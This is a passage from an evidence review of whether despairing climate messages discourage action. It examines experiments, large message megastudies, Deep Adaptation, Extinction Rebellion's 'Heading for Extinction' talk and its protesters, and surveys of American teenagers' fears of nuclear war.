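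The second group planned to save less energy, scoring 4.48 on a seven-point scale compared with 4.85 for the first group (*d* = 0.31). They were also less inclined to see wasting energy as morally wrong. Salomon and colleagues argue that the two results are connected, because people have little reason to feel guilty about an action that harms nobody. Yet both groups supported almost the same number of government energy policies, such as tax credits for hybrid cars and fees for plastic bags (*d* = 0.03).

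Both articles could be true, since turning down the heating can greatly reduce a household's emissions without visibly changing the world's. The discouraging article also said that saving energy was hard, which could have put readers off by itself. Without a group that read neither article, researchers could not tell whether one had discouraged people or the other had encouraged them.

In another experiment by the same researchers, with 296 participants, a comparison group read an article that did not mention climate change. Relative to that group, the discouraging article lowered belief in individual action by about half a standard deviation. When the researchers questioned 221 of the participants again about a week later, those who had read the discouraging article reported using more energy in the meantime. The averages suggest that it raised energy use more than the encouraging article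 lowered it. But these were self-reports, and by then the groups no longer differed in how much energy they intended to save, which is odd if the article had changed their behaviour.

Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Individualist–Collectivist Differences in Climate Change Inaction*, reported a larger effect in China. They gave some students at Nanjing University a passage presenting climate change as inherently intractable and others a neutral description of environmental problems. On a seven-point scale of reluctance to live a low-carbon life, the first group averaged 3.48 and the second 2.57 (*d* = 0.73).

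That figure is less reliable than it looks. The researchers split 198 students evenly into two groups, then excluded 17 who did not return their questionnaires. This left 98 in the first group and 83 in the group given the neutral passage, so 16 of the 17 must have come from the neutral group, and they may have been its most reluctant students. At least one published number is also wrong. The first group averaged 14.52 on a scale from 4 to 16 for how intractable climate change seemed, with a reported standard deviation of 5.58. With that average, the standard deviation could not exceed about 4.

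The claim that one person's energy savings are trivial is much weaker than the claim that it is too late for everyone, and it may even be a reason to want laws instead. This would explain why Salomon and colleagues found an effect on plans to save energy at home but not on support for policy. Someone who believes that laws would fail too has no reason to turn to them instead.

A pessimistic message about politics comes closer to telling readers that it is too late. *The Influence of Climate Change Efficacy Messages and Efficacy Beliefs*, a 2016 experiment, varied how news stories about climate change portrayed political action. Discouraging information about whether the political system responds to citizens lowered people's belief that it does. Encouraging information about their own ability to take part raised their confidence in that ability. Most of the other predicted effects on efficacy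 beliefs did not appear.

### People who already think it is too late

The pattern is clearer in surveys than in the experiments. In a 2019 comparison of several countries, Adam Mayer and Keith Smith found that people who believed climate change is unstoppable were less willing to change their behaviour or pay for action. Jennifer Marlon and colleagues found the same year that people in the United States with fatalistic beliefs were less engaged. Among 182 Chinese students surveyed by Xiang and colleagues, those who thought their own actions could do little about climate change had acted less often in the previous six months (a correlation of 0.48).

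As with the survey of antinuclear activists, people's behavior could cause the belief rather than result from it. People who do not want to give up flying or pay higher taxes may find it convenient to think that doing so would be useless. Or a third factor, such as distrust of government, could make people both gloomy and inactive. Statistical adjustments for politics or education remove only the differences that researchers measured.

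Another problem is the scale Xiang and colleagues used to measure belief in climate change. One of its three statements is "Climate change is an unstoppable process; we cannot do anything about it." The other two are that people have exaggerated how serious climate change is and that carbon dioxide has only a marginal effect on it. Someone who thinks the warming is natural would agree with all three. That person is fatalistic in a sense but has not despaired, and a scientist's warning that it is too late did not make them inactive.

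The results on feelings are no easier to interpret. In a British sample of 418 people, those who felt more dread supported climate policies less, while those who felt more fear supported them more. Feeling helpless did not predict policy support or how long people kept at a tedious task that paid for planting trees. But the researchers asked people at the end of the survey how they felt at that moment about anything, not just climate change.

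People can also expect a catastrophe without thinking it is too late to stop climate change. According to YouGov's *Americans are more likely to think climate change will be harmful*, a quarter of Americans think it at least somewhat likely that climate change will cause human extinction. In a larger international survey, about 60 per cent of people in high-income countries thought extinction likely when asked what would happen if nobody did anything to limit climate change. Someone who gives that answer can still believe strongly in action.

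### The "Climate Doom" experiment

Bilén, Sundemo and colleagues (2026) cite that international figure as one reason for the large experiment they report in *Misperceptions, Climate Change, and Policy Support*. They wanted to know more about "doomers", and had been debating whether people who consider collapse inevitable would back extreme policies or lose interest in policy altogether.

Before collecting any data, Bilén, Sundemo and Löfgren (2025) registered a plan, *Climate Doom and Policy Support*, to recruit 10,000 Americans through YouGov. One group of 2,000 would read projections of the effects of warming from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science. A second group, of 3,000, would read the same projections and forecasts of economic and population growth. The researchers would compare each group with a control group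 of the same size.

The study measures several outcomes that earlier experiments did not. Participants say whether they support mild measures, such as labelling, and drastic ones, such as large carbon taxes and bans on fossil fuels. They also say whether they approve of protests, including civil disobedience, and choose between keeping a small cash bonus and spending it on cutting emissions. The researchers planned a follow-up survey and calculated that they could detect differences of about four percentage points between a group and its control.

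The researchers predicted that information about growth as well as warming would raise support for mild measures and lower support for drastic ones. The second part implies that an overly bleak picture of the future makes people more willing to accept drastic policies. If bleakness mainly made people give up, correcting it should raise support for drastic policies too.

The experiment will still not show what a despair message does, because no participant reads that it is too late to stop climate change. The people it calls doomers expect worse climate impacts and believe that the IPCC projects a large fall in world population or income per person by 2100. Both rise in the middle-of-the-road scenario that the researchers use for comparison. A person could hold this mistaken belief about the projections and still think that cutting emissions would prevent the decline.

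By February 2026, the researchers had surveyed more than 10,000 people and had provisionally divided about 6,000 of them into doomers, people who underestimate the impacts of climate change, and a baseline group. They had not yet reported whether the information changed anyone's views, and no results appear to have come out since.

Another experiment, planned for the spring of 2026, comes closer to telling people that action is futile. According to *Wired to fail*, a conference abstract from that August, some participants would read that evolution has left humans badly equipped for distant, abstract threats. Others would read about successful climate campaigns or an unrelated topic. The researchers wanted to test whether explaining inaction as human nature makes people more fatalistic, less confident in collective action and less supportive of climate policy. The abstract gives no results.

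## Large trials that compare many climate messages

The experiments on climate fatalism each tested one or two messages and measured different things, so their results are hard to compare. In a *megastudy*, researchers randomly assign thousands of people to many different messages and give everyone the same questions and tasks. Several megastudies of climate messages have appeared since 2024. In the three described below, the researchers did not tell anyone it was too late, but they asked for people's opinions and also gave them a chance to do something for the climate.

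### A "doom and gloom" text in 63 countries

Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, tested eleven messages on 59,440 people in 63 countries. Behavioural scientists had submitted 36 ideas, and the organisers chose eleven that suited many countries and had support from earlier research. A control group read a passage from *Great Expectations*.

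One of the eleven was an illustrated text in the "doom and gloom" style. It told readers that climate change was happening faster than scientists had thought, and that anyone who worried mainly about polar bears and rising seas was "barely scratching the surface of what terrors are possible". It listed harms but did not say that action was futile, so it was an alarm message.

| What the researchers measured | Most effective message | Effect of the "doom and gloom" text |
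|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change (0 to 100) | Describing recent disasters in the reader's region (+2.3 points) | No clear change |
| Support for nine climate policies (0 to 100) | Writing a letter for a child to read in the future (+2.6 points) | No clear change overall |
| Willingness to share a climate tip on social media | The "doom and gloom" text | +12.1 percentage points |
| Pages completed in a tree-planting task (0 to 8) | None did better than the control passage | Fewer pages |

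The effect on sharing was by far the largest in the trial, but sharing took almost no effort, and the researchers counted anyone who said they were willing to do it. People were also agreeing to share a tip, not the frightening text. The tip was that giving up meat and dairy at two meals out of three could cut food-related emissions by 60 per cent, which the post called "an easy way" to fight climate change. Readers of the gloomy text had therefore seen a threat followed by something easy to do about it, the combination that should work best according to Witte's model. The result does not show that gloomy articles themselves spread further, although other researchers have found that negative content attracts more readers to online news.

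The text lowered support for climate policy among people who doubted climate change, both outright sceptics (belief below 35 on the 100-point scale) and people in the middle (up to about 65). Average belief was 85.7, so relatively few people were in this range, which helps explain why average support for climate policy hardly changed. The researchers estimated people's initial belief from answers they gave after reading the messages, so the exact boundaries are uncertain.

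The gloomy text also made sceptics more willing to share the climate tip, even though it reduced their support for climate policy. An organisation that judged its message by how often people shared it would have missed the loss of support.

### The tree-planting task

The researchers measured effort with a dull task at the end of the survey. Each page showed 60 numbers, and participants had to pick out every number with an even first digit and an odd second digit. For each page completed, the researchers paid for a real tree, up to eight per participant. People could stop whenever they liked without losing anything. The project planted 333,333 trees.

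People who had read the gloomy text completed fewer pages than the control group. So did those who had read about disasters in their region, written to a child, or seen a flyer inviting them to work with others against climate change. None of the eleven messages increased the number of pages completed.

The drop seems to have been modest. In the control group, 53.1 per cent completed all eight pages, compared with 50.7 per cent of all participants. The task was also better at detecting a fall than a rise, because more than half of the control group reached the maximum.

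In a linked study, researchers asked academics and members of the public to predict how the messages would affect Americans. The academics predicted the effects on beliefs and policy support more accurately than the public did, but neither group accurately predicted the effects on tree planting.

### Did the text discourage people or take too long?

Some members of the team wrote in Scientific American's *Beyond the Doom and Gloom, Here’s How to Stimulate Climate Action* that gloomy messages can "induce helplessness" and that one person's efforts may seem futile against such a large problem. They took the result as support for climate scientist Michael Mann's warning that doomism demoralises the public. In the research article, Vlasceanu and colleagues offered futility as only one of several possible explanations.

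Another possibility is that people ran out of patience. The control group had to spend only ten seconds on a passage from Dickens, while some of the messages took several minutes and included a writing task. The messages that reduced tree planting also took the longest. People who had just written a hundred words to a child may have been less willing to spend time sorting numbers afterward.

Vlasceanu and colleagues checked this by adjusting for the time people spent on each message. After the adjustment, five messages appeared to increase tree planting. One of them, which said that most of the reader's compatriots considered climate change an emergency, had reduced tree planting before the adjustment. Time can therefore explain all of at least one drop. Some other drops remained, but the article does not name the messages responsible, so it is unclear whether the gloomy text was among them.

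The adjustment does not settle the question either way, because the researchers assigned the messages at random but people chose how long to spend on them. A slow reader may have been fascinated or may have been doing something else, and these two kinds of reader would probably differ in how many pages they completed.

The effects of the other messages are a better reason to doubt that despair caused the drop. The letter asked people to describe what they were doing to leave behind a healthy planet, and the flyer told them that others were joining in. Neither message was despairing, but both had the same effect as the gloomy text. Just before the task, the researchers also told everyone that planting trees is one of the best ways to fight climate change. This should have made the task seem more worthwhile, though a reader who felt helpless may not have believed it.

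The researchers asked readers of the gloomy text how helpless and hopeful they felt before and after reading it. Those answers could have helped test the futility explanation, but the article does not report how they changed.

The researchers found no sign that people who agreed to post the tip felt they had done their part and put in less effort. In every group, people who were willing to share the tip also planted more trees. This does not rule out the effect, because people who care about the climate would tend to do both anyway.

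### What moved Americans to act

In *A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (2026), Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues tested 17 messages on 31,324 Americans and measured a broader range of activism. Public action included signing up for newsletters, sharing a video and promising to march. Political action included signing a petition, writing to a representative and promising to support candidates who would act on climate change. Financial action meant donating to an environmental organisation or promising to leave a bank that funds fossil fuels.

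This trial reduced differences in how long the groups spent on their tasks. The control group watched a four-minute video on tying knots, and the researchers adjusted the messages in advance so that most would take four to five minutes. The supplement, *A Megastudy of Behavioral Interventions* by Goldwert and Vlasceanu, also gives results adjusted for any remaining differences. The table shows six of the messages, with effects in points on a 100-point scale.

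| Message | Public action | Political action | Financial action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective action works and makes people happier | +8 | +4 | +6 |
| Pollution is spoiling America's sacred landscapes | +6 | +3 | +6 |
| Write a letter for a child to read in 2055 | +8 | +4 | +7 |
| Disasters will hurt the vulnerable most, but people can prevent this | +4 | +1 (not significant) | +5 |
| Exhausted migrating birds are falling from the sky | +3 (not significant) | 0 (not significant) | +7 |
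| Climate action also brings jobs and better health | +3 (not significant) | 0 (not significant) | +2 (not significant) |

Without the adjustment for time, the message about collective action raised public action by 10 points and political action by 6, the largest gains in the trial. People who saw it took a short quiz on whether sharing a video, writing to an official, donating and marching could help. The quiz corrected those who answered no. Participants then read about a successful campaign and the friendships people make through activism. Follow-up experiments suggested that both the belief that action works and the promise of good feelings contributed to the effect.

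The quiz covered nearly the same actions that the researchers then invited people to take. Some participants may have acted because they now believed these actions were effective, and others because they had guessed what the researchers wanted. Either way, the message was the opposite of a despair message, and it outperformed most of the others.

But a message did not have to be optimistic to work. The rather bleak message about landscapes described polluted air in the Great Smoky Mountains, burning sequoias and a geyser that might dry up, and asked people how disgusted they felt. It then urged them to fight for these places "before it is too late". This message increased donations the most, and it raised financial action even among Republicans, whom most of the other messages hardly affected. The cheerful message about jobs and health had no measurable effect.

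The fourth message in the table most resembles a conventional fear appeal. Participants saw pictures of extreme climate disasters and rated how fair it was that children, the elderly and the poor would suffer most. They then read that people could prevent this through collective action and innovation. The message increased public and financial action and reduced no outcome. That may be because it included a remedy, or because a four-minute video was a fairer comparison than ten seconds of reading Dickens. The two trials differ in both respects, so we cannot tell which mattered.

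About 21,300 of the 31,324 people finished the questions about action. When Goldwert and colleagues tested how much the dropouts could have distorted the results, the collective-action and landscape messages still had clear effects, as did a quiz that corrected people's beliefs about what climate change costs households. The effects of many other messages shrank and lost statistical significance.

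### How costly were the actions?

People who saw the fear-and-remedy message had 17 per cent higher odds than the control group of writing to a representative in support of climate action. Judging from the published statistics, this comparison included everyone who started the survey and counted those who left early as not having written. About 20 per cent of the control group left before reaching the questions about action, compared with 11 per cent of those who saw the message. Among people who reached those questions, about 42 per cent of each group wrote a supportive letter.

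The frightening message may therefore have kept more people in the survey without making them more inclined to write. Several other messages also lost fewer people than the video about knots. The letter to a child lost 31 per cent, which supports the idea that demanding exercises use up people's patience. A letter to a representative could be as short as ten characters, though the researchers used a language model to check that it expressed a clear view.

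Participants divided $10 between themselves and an environmental organisation. The researchers carried out the choices of 100 people picked at random from more than 20,000, so giving away the whole $10 cost each person less than five cents on average. The message about landscapes raised the average donation from the $10 by about 70 cents.

The other American trial, reported in *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026), tested the ten kinds of climate message that researchers cite most often on 13,544 people. Six of the ten changed several attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points, and Democrats and Republicans responded much alike. None of the ten increased donations to environmental causes. In five smaller earlier studies, with 3,216 people altogether, the same team found little evidence that three of the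 most famous strategies persuade anyone.

The null result on donations deserves considerable weight because a journal accepted the study's plan in August 2023, before the results were known. Chance could explain part of the disagreement with Goldwert and colleagues, who picked the best of 17 messages after seeing all the results. Their messages may also have been more absorbing, since many had people write about their own lives, whereas Voelkel and colleagues describe theirs as short.

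The trials suggest that a few minutes of reading or writing can change what people say, what they will do when it takes only a click, and perhaps how they divide a small windfall. The tree-planting task demanded the most sustained effort, and no message improved performance on it unless the researchers adjusted for time. Joining an organisation or changing career takes far more effort than the task's eight pages of numbers, so a message's success at getting attention is weak evidence that it would recruit anyone.

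### One message against years of headlines

All three trials measured responses soon after a single message. Goldwert and colleagues also invited people back two weeks later, and about a quarter returned, or roughly 450 per group. They found no differences between any of the groups and the control group. The follow-up would probably have detected the largest original effect if it had lasted at full strength, but could easily have missed a smaller one.

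People who worry about doomism usually worry about the effect of reading bleak forecasts for years. The trials provide little evidence about that effect, partly because the control groups had been reading the same news as everyone else. If a decade of gloomy headlines had discouraged people, it would have discouraged both groups, and comparing them would not reveal it. The trial in 63 countries measured the effect of one more gloomy text on top of everything participants had already read.

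Small effects might also build up. Suppose each gloomy article made a reader 1 per cent less likely to volunteer for a climate group, an effect too small for any of these trials to detect. A hundred articles would cut the reader's chance of volunteering by about 63 per cent if the effects accumulated, but would barely change it if each effect wore off before the next article. Readers might also stop reacting to the warnings, as some of Caldicott's audiences seem to have done, or stop reading about the subject.

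Goldwert and colleagues call for research on repeated exposure. An experiment could randomly assign people to receive gloomy, hopeful or unrelated articles every week for a year, then count how many joined a group or went to a meeting. Participants would need a good reason to stay, since about three-quarters of the people in Goldwert's trial did not come back after two weeks.

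## Deep Adaptation and Extinction Rebellion

None of the experiments on climate messages tested whether a bleak message makes people join an organisation or risk arrest. In Britain in 2018 and 2019 many people did both, while two unusually bleak messages were spreading through the climate movement. One was an academic paper, "Deep Adaptation", and the other was a recruitment talk by a new protest group, Extinction Rebellion (XR).

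### What "Deep Adaptation" claimed and asked

Jem Bendell, a professor at the University of Cumbria, had worked on corporate sustainability for over twenty years before he concluded that it was too late to prevent climate change from causing social collapse. *Deep Adaptation* (Bendell, 2018) invited readers to reassess their work and lives in the face of "inevitable near term social collapse". The journal he sent it to asked for major changes, and one reviewer asked him not to dishearten readers. Bendell refused and published the paper through his university. By his account, people downloaded it more than half a million times in the following year.

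Bendell argued that the climate was changing faster than the IPCC had predicted. He expected massive damage to farming within twenty years, with starvation, disease and war even in rich countries. He described the outlook as "inevitable collapse, probable catastrophe and possible extinction", and told readers, "You will fear being violently killed before starving to death."

Bendell asked his readers to grieve and to consider leaving jobs that no longer made sense. He gave them three questions to discuss with others: what they wanted to keep, what they should let go of, and what they could bring back from earlier ways of life. His examples included withdrawing from coastlines and eating food in season. In a 2020 revision, he added a fourth question about whom to make peace with.

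Bendell's "Deep Adaptation" offers no hope of preventing collapse, but some hope of reducing the suffering it causes. Fauci similarly distinguished catching Omicron from becoming seriously ill. Bendell also wrote that cutting emissions was "more critical than ever". Readers who believed him still had plenty to do, though he mostly suggested preparation rather than campaigning.

### The recruitment talk

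XR called its talk "Heading for Extinction (and What to Do About It)". A Cardiff University study, *Heading for Extinction* (2023), compares four versions of it, using recordings and interviews with the people who wrote them. The researcher was involved in XR, knew the interviewees and analysed only the half of the talk about science.

Roger Hallam, one of XR's founders, produced the first version of the talk in the first half of 2018, before Bendell's paper came out. He began with the bad news, showing a graph of Arctic sea ice with trend lines falling to zero and telling the audience that the ice would be gone by 2022. He said that two degrees of warming were already locked in and that mainstream climate scientists were "obsessed with positivity". He kept repeating that this was all certain.

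Hallam wanted listeners to go through a "dark night of the soul" after hearing the bad news, like someone who learns they have cancer, cries all night and accepts it in the morning. He asked whether they could look their grandchildren in the eye and say they had done what they could. Then he asked for volunteers to go to prison. He expected the state to overreact by jailing peaceful protesters, and thought sympathy for them would bring in far more people.

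Hallam accepted that most listeners would get upset and leave, because he expected the few who thought "I want to do something anyway" to do far more than go on a march. In 1986, Sandman and Valenti had made much the same prediction about frightening speeches, but they treated driving people away as a reason not to give such speeches. Hallam thought he needed only 1,000 people willing to go to prison and could find them in 300 meetings, or about three volunteers a meeting. If only 1 per cent of listeners volunteered, a figure he used for the sake of argument, each meeting would need an audience of more than 300.

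Later editors made the talk less and less despairing:

| Version | What it said about the future | Main appeal | What it asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, early 2018 | Catastrophe is certain | Horror and conscience | Volunteers for prison |
| Second, autumn 2018 | The risks are huge but uncertain | Grief and duty to loved ones | People willing to risk arrest |
| Third, 2019 | The IPCC's forecasts are frightening enough | Reasoned argument, with some fear | Civil disobedience, or support for those doing it |
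| Fifth, 2020 | Everyone knows there is a crisis | Anger at governments and companies | Joining, with little mention of arrest |

The second version, which XR wrote for its first protest, had a slide that read "grief is welcome here". Its author still wanted to jolt people, but left them something to prevent by saying that the climate "could" tip into a much hotter state. According to Extinction Rebellion's *Heading for Extinction and What To Do About It*, speakers gave the facts and then asked the audience to take "bold, immediate, and sacrificial action". About 1,500 people came to the first protest, in October 2018.

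By 2020, the talk's editors were cutting every sentence they thought did not recruit, including most of the science. One editor thought the people willing to be arrested had already joined, so the talk now had to attract more cautious ones. The changes also reflected the pandemic, which had moved meetings online, and speakers' complaints that the science was too heavy. The cuts therefore do not show that the first version had failed, and the study does not report how many people each version recruited.

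### New to protest, but not to the cause

Saunders, Doherty and Hayes (2020), in *A New Climate Movement?*, surveyed people at XR's two large London protests in April and October 2019. They interviewed 303 people on the spot, and 232 filled in a longer questionnaire. They followed the court hearings of 144 people charged after the April protest. Police arrested 1,076 people in April, so XR had found the thousand volunteers it wanted. The courts mostly gave them minor penalties.

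Many Extinction Rebellion protesters had little experience of protest. About 10 per cent had never been on a demonstration before, compared with 5 per cent of people at two London climate marches in 2009 and 2010. Half had been on five or fewer, compared with about a third of the earlier marchers. Of the 94 defendants researchers saw plead guilty, only two had previous convictions for protest. This is surprising because people usually start with an ordinary march rather than by blocking a road.

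Most were already environmentalists, however. Three-quarters belonged to an environmental organisation, and 59 per cent felt closest to the Green Party. Only one person felt closest to the Conservatives, although Hallam had wanted to appeal to the right as well as the left. About 86 per cent had a degree or were studying for one. XR had persuaded people who already cared about the climate to break the law, but it had converted few others.

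When asked how climate change made them feel, the protesters most often chose frustration, worry and anger. Hopelessness and powerlessness came last, but more than half still felt them "quite" or "very much". Over 70 per cent of all the protesters thought that their own participation could affect public policy, and over 80 per cent thought that organised groups could have a lot of impact. At least a fifth must therefore have felt hopeless about the climate and still believed that their own participation could affect policy.

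Hallam had told audiences that people who make sacrifices tend not to be motivated by the outcome. Among the protesters, 96 per cent said they were morally obliged to take part, but 99.5 per cent also wanted to put pressure on politicians. That aim made them more like Tyler and McGraw's antinuclear activists than like Colorado's altruistic fatalists.

The survey probably makes XR's audience look more hopeful than it was. It missed anyone who heard the talk, despaired and stayed at home. Only about 15 per cent of people given a link to the questionnaire completed it, though those who did closely resembled the other protesters in most respects except age. Being in a crowd that has just closed a bridge may also raise people's confidence in protest.

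### Did despair recruit people?

Sian Vaughan, a retired head teacher from Pembrokeshire, describes joining XR in an afterword to the survey. A stark IPCC report in October 2018 and Greta Thunberg's school strike had already left Vaughan alarmed and ashamed of doing nothing. Vaughan gave up flying but doubted it would make much difference. Vaughan then heard the talk and found it terrifying, but it also offered something to do: "XR was offering a model for action, which was what I needed." The following April, police arrested Vaughan twice.

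A comparison with Deep Adaptation supports this recruit's story, which proves little on its own. Bendell's readers read a forecast at least as bleak as the one in XR's talk. Thousands joined his Deep Adaptation Forum, where they mainly helped each other cope emotionally and discussed how to live through a collapse, while XR's recruits blocked roads. Each group largely did what the people addressing it had asked, though the two audiences overlapped and probably differed in other ways.

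Bendell's own account of the overlap, in openDemocracy's *To criticise Deep Adaptation, start here*, supports this. He writes that many people who expected collapse joined XR but kept that expectation to themselves. In public they called for deep cuts in emissions, because they thought these worth attempting. Bendell also turned down major publishers and television stations in 2018 because he feared the news would merely shock people who had nobody to discuss it with.

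The timing also counts against the idea that certainty of doom recruited people. XR grew fastest in 2019, after its speakers had stopped calling catastrophe certain. Hallam's version may have recruited some of the organisers who made that growth possible, but it cannot explain the crowds. Thunberg and the IPCC were also bringing people into the climate movement at the time, as Vaughan's case shows.

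Despair may still have helped recruit people who were already frightened. The second version's author noticed that audiences were relieved to hear someone say aloud how bad things were. Interviews with dozens of XR activists, cited in the Cardiff study, found that many had drawn a kind of hope from grief and loss. For such people, the bad news probably made an ordinary march seem inadequate, and XR then offered them something more drastic. This offer was probably the main reason they joined, and a frightening but less hopeless talk would likely have worked about as well.

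### The dispute over doomism

Some of XR's own members wanted it to drop the claim that collapse was inevitable. Nicholas, Hall and Schmidt (2020), in *The faulty science, doomism, and flawed conclusions of Deep Adaptation*, wrote as scientists and climate activists. They agreed that governments were failing and that civil disobedience was justified, but said that Bendell had misread the science in three main ways:

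- Bendell relied on the physicist Peter Wadhams, who expected the Arctic to lose its summer ice within a few years and thought this would add half as much again to the warming from carbon dioxide. That would be about 0.4°C. Other research put the effect at 0.15 to 0.2°C, about half of which had already happened.
- Bendell suggested that methane escaping from the Arctic could push warming out of human control. Nicholas and colleagues put these emissions at 2 to 10 million tons a year, compared with about 100 million from fossil fuels.
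- Bendell treated "non-linear" change as if it meant unstoppable change. COVID-19 infections had also grown non-linearly, and in most countries distancing had slowed them.

Bendell replied that the article misrepresented him 26 times, and that he had never claimed the Arctic seabed was already releasing large amounts of methane. But in his 2020 revision he described inevitable collapse as something he believed, and conceded that the paper did not prove it. Even if he had been right about the ice and the methane, he would still have needed to show that no government or society could cope with the results. Hallam's forecast about the ice was wrong, since the ice survived the summer of 2022.

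The critics also thought the message was harmful. Nicholas and colleagues argued that if collapse were inevitable, it would make no sense to rebel against governments that were about to fall apart. They cited a survey of 50,000 people that linked fatalism about climate change to inaction. Like the similar surveys already described, it could not show which came first. They also admitted that Deep Adaptation motivated some people to act, because it ended the strain of watching everyone else carry on as normal.

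In Harvard Gazette's *Forget ‘doomers.’ Warming can be stopped, top climate scientist says* (2024), the climate scientist Michael Mann says that the science doesn't justify doomism, that doomism may lead to inaction, and that "bad actors" encourage it. Lefroy, in *A doomscrollers guide to climate hyperbole*, applies Mann's argument to Deep Adaptation. The writer Jeremy Lent, whom Bendell answers in an article on the website Resilience, worries less about apathy than that people who are busy preparing for doom will not work for political and economic change.

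In *Let's tell the moodsplainers they're wrong and then get back to work*, Bendell (2023) says it is too late to save consumer societies, but not too late to save as much of nature and humanity as possible. He complains that psychologists study people as consumers, for instance by asking whether they will recycle more, when the problem is political. He also points out that the founders of Extinction Rebellion expected catastrophe, as the movement's name suggests, and started a mass movement anyway.

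XR is a counterexample to the strongest version of Mann's argument, that people who expect catastrophe will do nothing. Bendell's complaint about consumers is also partly fair, since Salomon and colleagues found that a discouraging article affected plans to save energy at home but not support for policy. But the founders of a protest group are a poor guide to how everyone else will react, and Hallam himself expected most of his audience to walk away. Lent's objection holds up better, because what happened in the Deep Adaptation Forum is roughly what he feared. Mann's point about bad actors is separate, since someone could promote doomism to delay action without discouraging anybody.

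### Emergency declarations, new laws and tired activists

On 1 May 2019, less than a week after the April protests ended, the House of Commons approved a motion declaring a climate emergency. In June, Parliament set a legal target of net zero emissions by 2050, 25 years later than XR had demanded. *Heading for Extinction* credits the protests with a wave of such declarations and a dramatic shift in public opinion. The protests probably hastened the Commons motion, but the motion had no legal force, and the government had asked its advisers about a net zero target roughly two weeks before XR's first protest.

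The public became more concerned about the climate, but polls in 2019 found that more people opposed the blockades than supported them. The worst moment came that October, when a few activists stopped trains at Canning Town in east London and angry commuters dragged one of them off a carriage roof. Most of XR had opposed the action. Nicholas and colleagues note that one of the protesters reportedly justified it by citing the discredited predictions of Guy McPherson, a retired ecologist who had forecast the end of civilisation by 2018. If so, despair led to action in this case, but the action lost the movement support.

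The government responded to XR and to later groups, such as Insulate Britain and Just Stop Oil, with tougher laws. A 2022 act allowed courts to imprison people for blocking a road, and a 2023 act made it a crime for protesters to lock themselves to things. In 2024 a judge sentenced Hallam to five years in prison for plotting to block a motorway, and an appeal court later cut the sentence to four. Hallam had predicted that imprisonment would attract far more sympathisers, but they did not appear. XR had already announced in January 2023 that it would move away from public disruption as its main tactic.

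By then Hallam had left XR. In 2021 he complained that a "middle class liberal" leadership had taken the hard truths out of the talk to avoid upsetting people. The talk was retired in June 2024, according to Extinction Rebellion's *Heading for Extinction*.

Vaughan's morale broke earlier, after two weeks of mass disruption in October 2019 drew little response from the government and the press. The atomic scientists had lost heart in 1947 for a similar reason. Vaughan's despair did not come from the talk, after which Vaughan had set up a local group, trained other activists and protested in Cardiff and London. Vaughan still meant to return to protesting after the pandemic lockdown.

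## Young people's plans and scientists' morale under nuclear and climate threat

Most people who joined Extinction Rebellion already cared about the climate, and joining did not require them to retrain. A field such as climate science or arms control also needs young people to choose a degree and then a job in it, and to stay for decades. Since the late 1970s, researchers have often asked young people how they feel about nuclear war and, more recently, about climate change, but have seldom checked what those young people went on to do.

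### American teenagers and nuclear war

The psychiatrist William Beardslee helped start this research between 1978 and 1980, when he and John Mack gave questionnaires to 1,143 students, most of them teenagers, in three American cities. Most were concerned about some aspect of the nuclear threat, but very few had taken an active position on it. In *Children's and Adolescents' Perceptions of the Threat of Nuclear War* (1986), a review of this and later studies, Beardslee acknowledged that he and Mack had not sampled schools systematically. He also acknowledged that they had asked only about nuclear matters, so the students knew what the researchers were interested in and could not rank nuclear war against their other worries.

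Prompting does seem to affect how often students express concern about nuclear war. When another team asked 356 high-school students around Chicago about problems facing the world, only about a fifth brought up nuclear war or nuclear energy. In California, researchers put nuclear war on a list of 20 possible worries, and 58 per cent of 913 students said they were worried or very worried about it. They still worried more about their parents dying and getting bad grades.

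The best figures come from Monitoring the Future, a yearly survey of high-school seniors, who are mostly 17 or 18. Jerald Bachman and colleagues questioned between 16,000 and 19,000 of them each spring, in about 130 schools across the country. Beardslee gives these results:

| Seniors who | 1976 | 1982 |
|---|---|---|
| Often worried about nuclear war (boys) | 7.2% | 31.2% |
| Never worried about it (boys) | 19.9% | 4.6% |
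| Expected nuclear or biological annihilation of all mankind in their lifetime (boys) | 23.1% | 35.3% |
| Expected the same (girls) | 20.2% | 36.0% |

Frequent worry among boys more than quadrupled, while the share expecting annihilation rose by about half. Even so, by 1982 more than a third of seniors expected annihilation, a forecast as bleak as most messages of despair. If such a belief stops young people from planning a career, some sign of that should have appeared in the 1980s.

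In a 1984 Gallup poll of 514 teenagers, about half said that the possibility of nuclear war had influenced their plans for the future, and a quarter called the influence serious. These answers could reflect either motivation or discouragement, since a teenager who had decided to study physics to work on arms control could have given the same answer as one who had stopped doing homework. In interviews with 31 Boston teenagers, some planned to move away from cities because of the threat, and a few had decided not to have children.

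In Bachman's survey, seniors who did not plan to go to college were consistently more pessimistic than those who did. Fear of war may have put some of them off college, but teenagers with poor prospects may also be more pessimistic about the world. Comparing the pessimists' later careers with everyone else's would therefore not have shown whether pessimism had affected their plans. Beardslee concluded that nobody had studied how these attitudes affected behaviour.

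### Students who worried and students who despaired

*Nuclear anxiety* was the usual name for what all these surveys measured. *Nuclear Despair and Nuclear Concern among U.S. High School Seniors*, a paper based on the Monitoring the Future data, split it into separate scales for concern and despair. According to a master's thesis by Powell, the concern scale depended mainly on how often students worried about nuclear war. The two scales were almost unrelated, so students who worried a lot were about as likely to despair as those who worried less.

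Students who scored high on concern took more interest in government, cared more about other social problems and had more faith that they could influence politics. They were also more likely to oppose unilateral disarmament, so they were not simply supporters of the peace movement. Students who scored high on despair tended to have low self-esteem, feel alienated from politics, misbehave and show signs of poor mental health.

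Other surveys found much the same about worry. The most worried Californian students scored better on self-esteem and adjustment than their classmates and were more hopeful that people could prevent a nuclear war. Toronto students who were most often afraid thought more about their own futures and expected to have more political influence. Those who said they were not afraid at all felt the most helpless and were least interested in planning ahead. Adult antinuclear activists had shown the same mix of worry and confidence.

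A field looking for recruits would presumably want the concerned students, and the weak correlation between the scales suggests that a speaker could worry an audience without making it despair. But the correlations do not show that a gloomy speaker can cause despair. Unhappy teenagers may agree with hopeless statements about the world because they feel hopeless about their own lives. If so, a more encouraging speaker would not have helped them much.

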